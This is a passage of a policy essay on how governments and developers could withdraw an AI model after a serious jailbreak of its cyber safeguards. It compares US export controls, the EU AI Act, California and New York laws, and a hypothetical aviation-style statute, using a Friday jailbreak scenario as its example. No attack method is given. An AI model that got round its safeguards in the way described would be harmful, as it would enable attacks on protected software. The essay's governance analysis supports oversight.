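The simplest arrangement is to let the developer decide. The developer knows the model best, can act fastest and already holds the records of what users did. Reddie accepts that companies may have expertise that governments lack, but notes that their commercial incentives do not always match the public's interests. The break-even figures also suggested this. A developer can reasonably make the first decision, but someone else needs the power to overrule it.

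Emergency powers for a government agency would provide that check. The best justification for them is that a dangerous ability cannot be called back once it spreads. Tech Policy Press makes this argument against Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things, warning that officials may act too late if they wait for proof that a model adds something new. The argument is persuasive for a broad jailbreak, but much less so where attackers have good substitutes and officials could take a few days to check the facts.

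The June order was close to a pure use of emergency power, and it is also the best example for opponents of such powers. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, since Amazon's report was real and officials did lift the controls. But without a published standard for such an order, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a safety decision or a punishment. Other developers may then conclude that they should stay on good terms with the administration instead of improving their classifiers.

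Anthropic wants a statutory process with published rules. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block dangerous models but warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power." Amodei's accompanying essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Anthropic published the proposal two days before the order, so this condition cannot have been a response to it.

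In November Amodei went further, proposing mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and embedded evaluators at other companies as well as his own. He also proposed slowing AI down by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His wording leaves unclear what should happen when a model passes its tests and someone breaks its safeguards three days later. A statute would have to cover continued deployment explicitly, or it would have the same gap as most companies' own policies.

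Anthropic's framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, Quartz reports. Start-ups would be exempt, which partly answers the suspicion that large firms support regulation because they can afford it and smaller rivals cannot. But a small company could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model into a dangerous product without reaching either financial limit, so a model's capability is a better test than the company's size for deciding which models a withdrawal power should cover.

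Large firms could also gain influence over the standard. They are already drafting the severity scale an agency would most likely adopt, and companies with commercial interests gave the government its evidence in June. Amazon sells its own models as well as Anthropic's. A rival that finds a jailbreak should report it, but the agency should have to reproduce the result itself and publish who made the report once that is safe.

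An agency can also be too weak to be effective. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposed framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The Center for AI Safety reports that the administration gave several national security agencies a share of model testing in June and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, although CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models. A published standard is much less useful if the test results stay secret.

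American aviation law shows how to combine speed with a fair hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's or pilot's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. A similar rule for AI would let an agency act on a serious jailbreak the same evening and have someone outside the agency examine the evidence within a week. The comparison is imperfect because AI testers lack the decades of accident data that aviation inspectors have. Even so, a reviewer could establish within five days whether a jailbreak works on difficult targets, which was the main fact in dispute over Fable 5.

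### A jailbreak reported on a Friday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Friday a researcher sends an American developer a method for making its most capable public model find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The developer's staff reproduce it by noon. Nobody knows of any attack that has used the method. The model is on sale in the United States and Europe. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical American statute, based on the aviation rules, that would require serious jailbreaks to be reported within 24 hours.

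| Regime | Who must be told | Who can order a withdrawal | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Nobody, unless the company has promised to | The developer | Friday | Nobody |
| US export controls | Nobody by general rule; Anthropic has promised to tell the government | The Commerce Department | Friday | Anyone directly and adversely affected, within 45 days |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, if this counts as a serious incident | The Commission, for the EU only | Days if urgent; otherwise at least two weeks | The provider, in the General Court |
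| California's SB 53 | Probably nobody until harm occurs | Nobody | No order possible | Nothing to appeal |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably nobody until harm occurs | Nobody | No order possible | Nothing to appeal |
| Hypothetical statute | The agency, by Saturday | The agency, for a limited period | Friday | The developer, with a first ruling within a week |

If the developer decides alone, the outcome depends on which employees take part in the decision. They could withdraw the model the same day, or send every security request to a weaker model and keep the rest of the product running. They could also assume that the researcher who found the flaw won't disclose it, and spend three weeks on a more precise repair. Customers and the public might never learn which risk the developer had accepted on their behalf.

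If someone told the Commerce Department about a universal jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards, the department could use export controls to issue an order by letter the same day, and foreign users would lose access that night. The developer could apply for a license, which the department normally has up to 90 days to decide on, or appeal to the Under Secretary while the order remained in force. If the developer could verify users' nationality, Americans would keep using the model despite the known weakness.

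In Europe, the developer would have to report a serious incident "without undue delay." The Act defines such an incident by actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that nobody has misused may not count. The AI Office could still hear about it from a business customer or a whistleblower. If the Commission gave formal notice that same Friday and allowed the normal ten working days, it would have to wait two weeks to act. It could move faster by declaring the case urgent, but it has never done this with an AI model. Its decision also would not stop an attacker in Brazil from using the model against a hospital in Spain.

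State officials in California and New York would probably not hear about the jailbreak. If an attacker used it the following week to cause a disaster, the developer would have 15 days to report the disaster in California and, from January, 72 hours in New York. Those reports could help investigators and legislators, but they would come too late to inform a decision about withdrawal.

Under the hypothetical statute, the developer would tell the agency on Friday afternoon, and the agency's testers would try to reproduce the jailbreak that evening. If they succeeded, the agency would first ask whether the developer could block the affected functions overnight. If the developer could not, the agency would order the model offline and give written reasons. The developer could petition the reviewing board by Sunday evening and would have an answer by the next Friday. A mistaken order would then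 last about seven days instead of the 18 that Fable 5 spent offline. At the invented cost of $50 million a day used earlier, that would be $350 million, not counting the cost of switching models. This expense is a good reason to require the agency to reproduce the jailbreak before it acts.

Any such order should also exempt the people needed to end it. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom Rozenshtein thought might be needed to fix the problem. The shutdown also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time.
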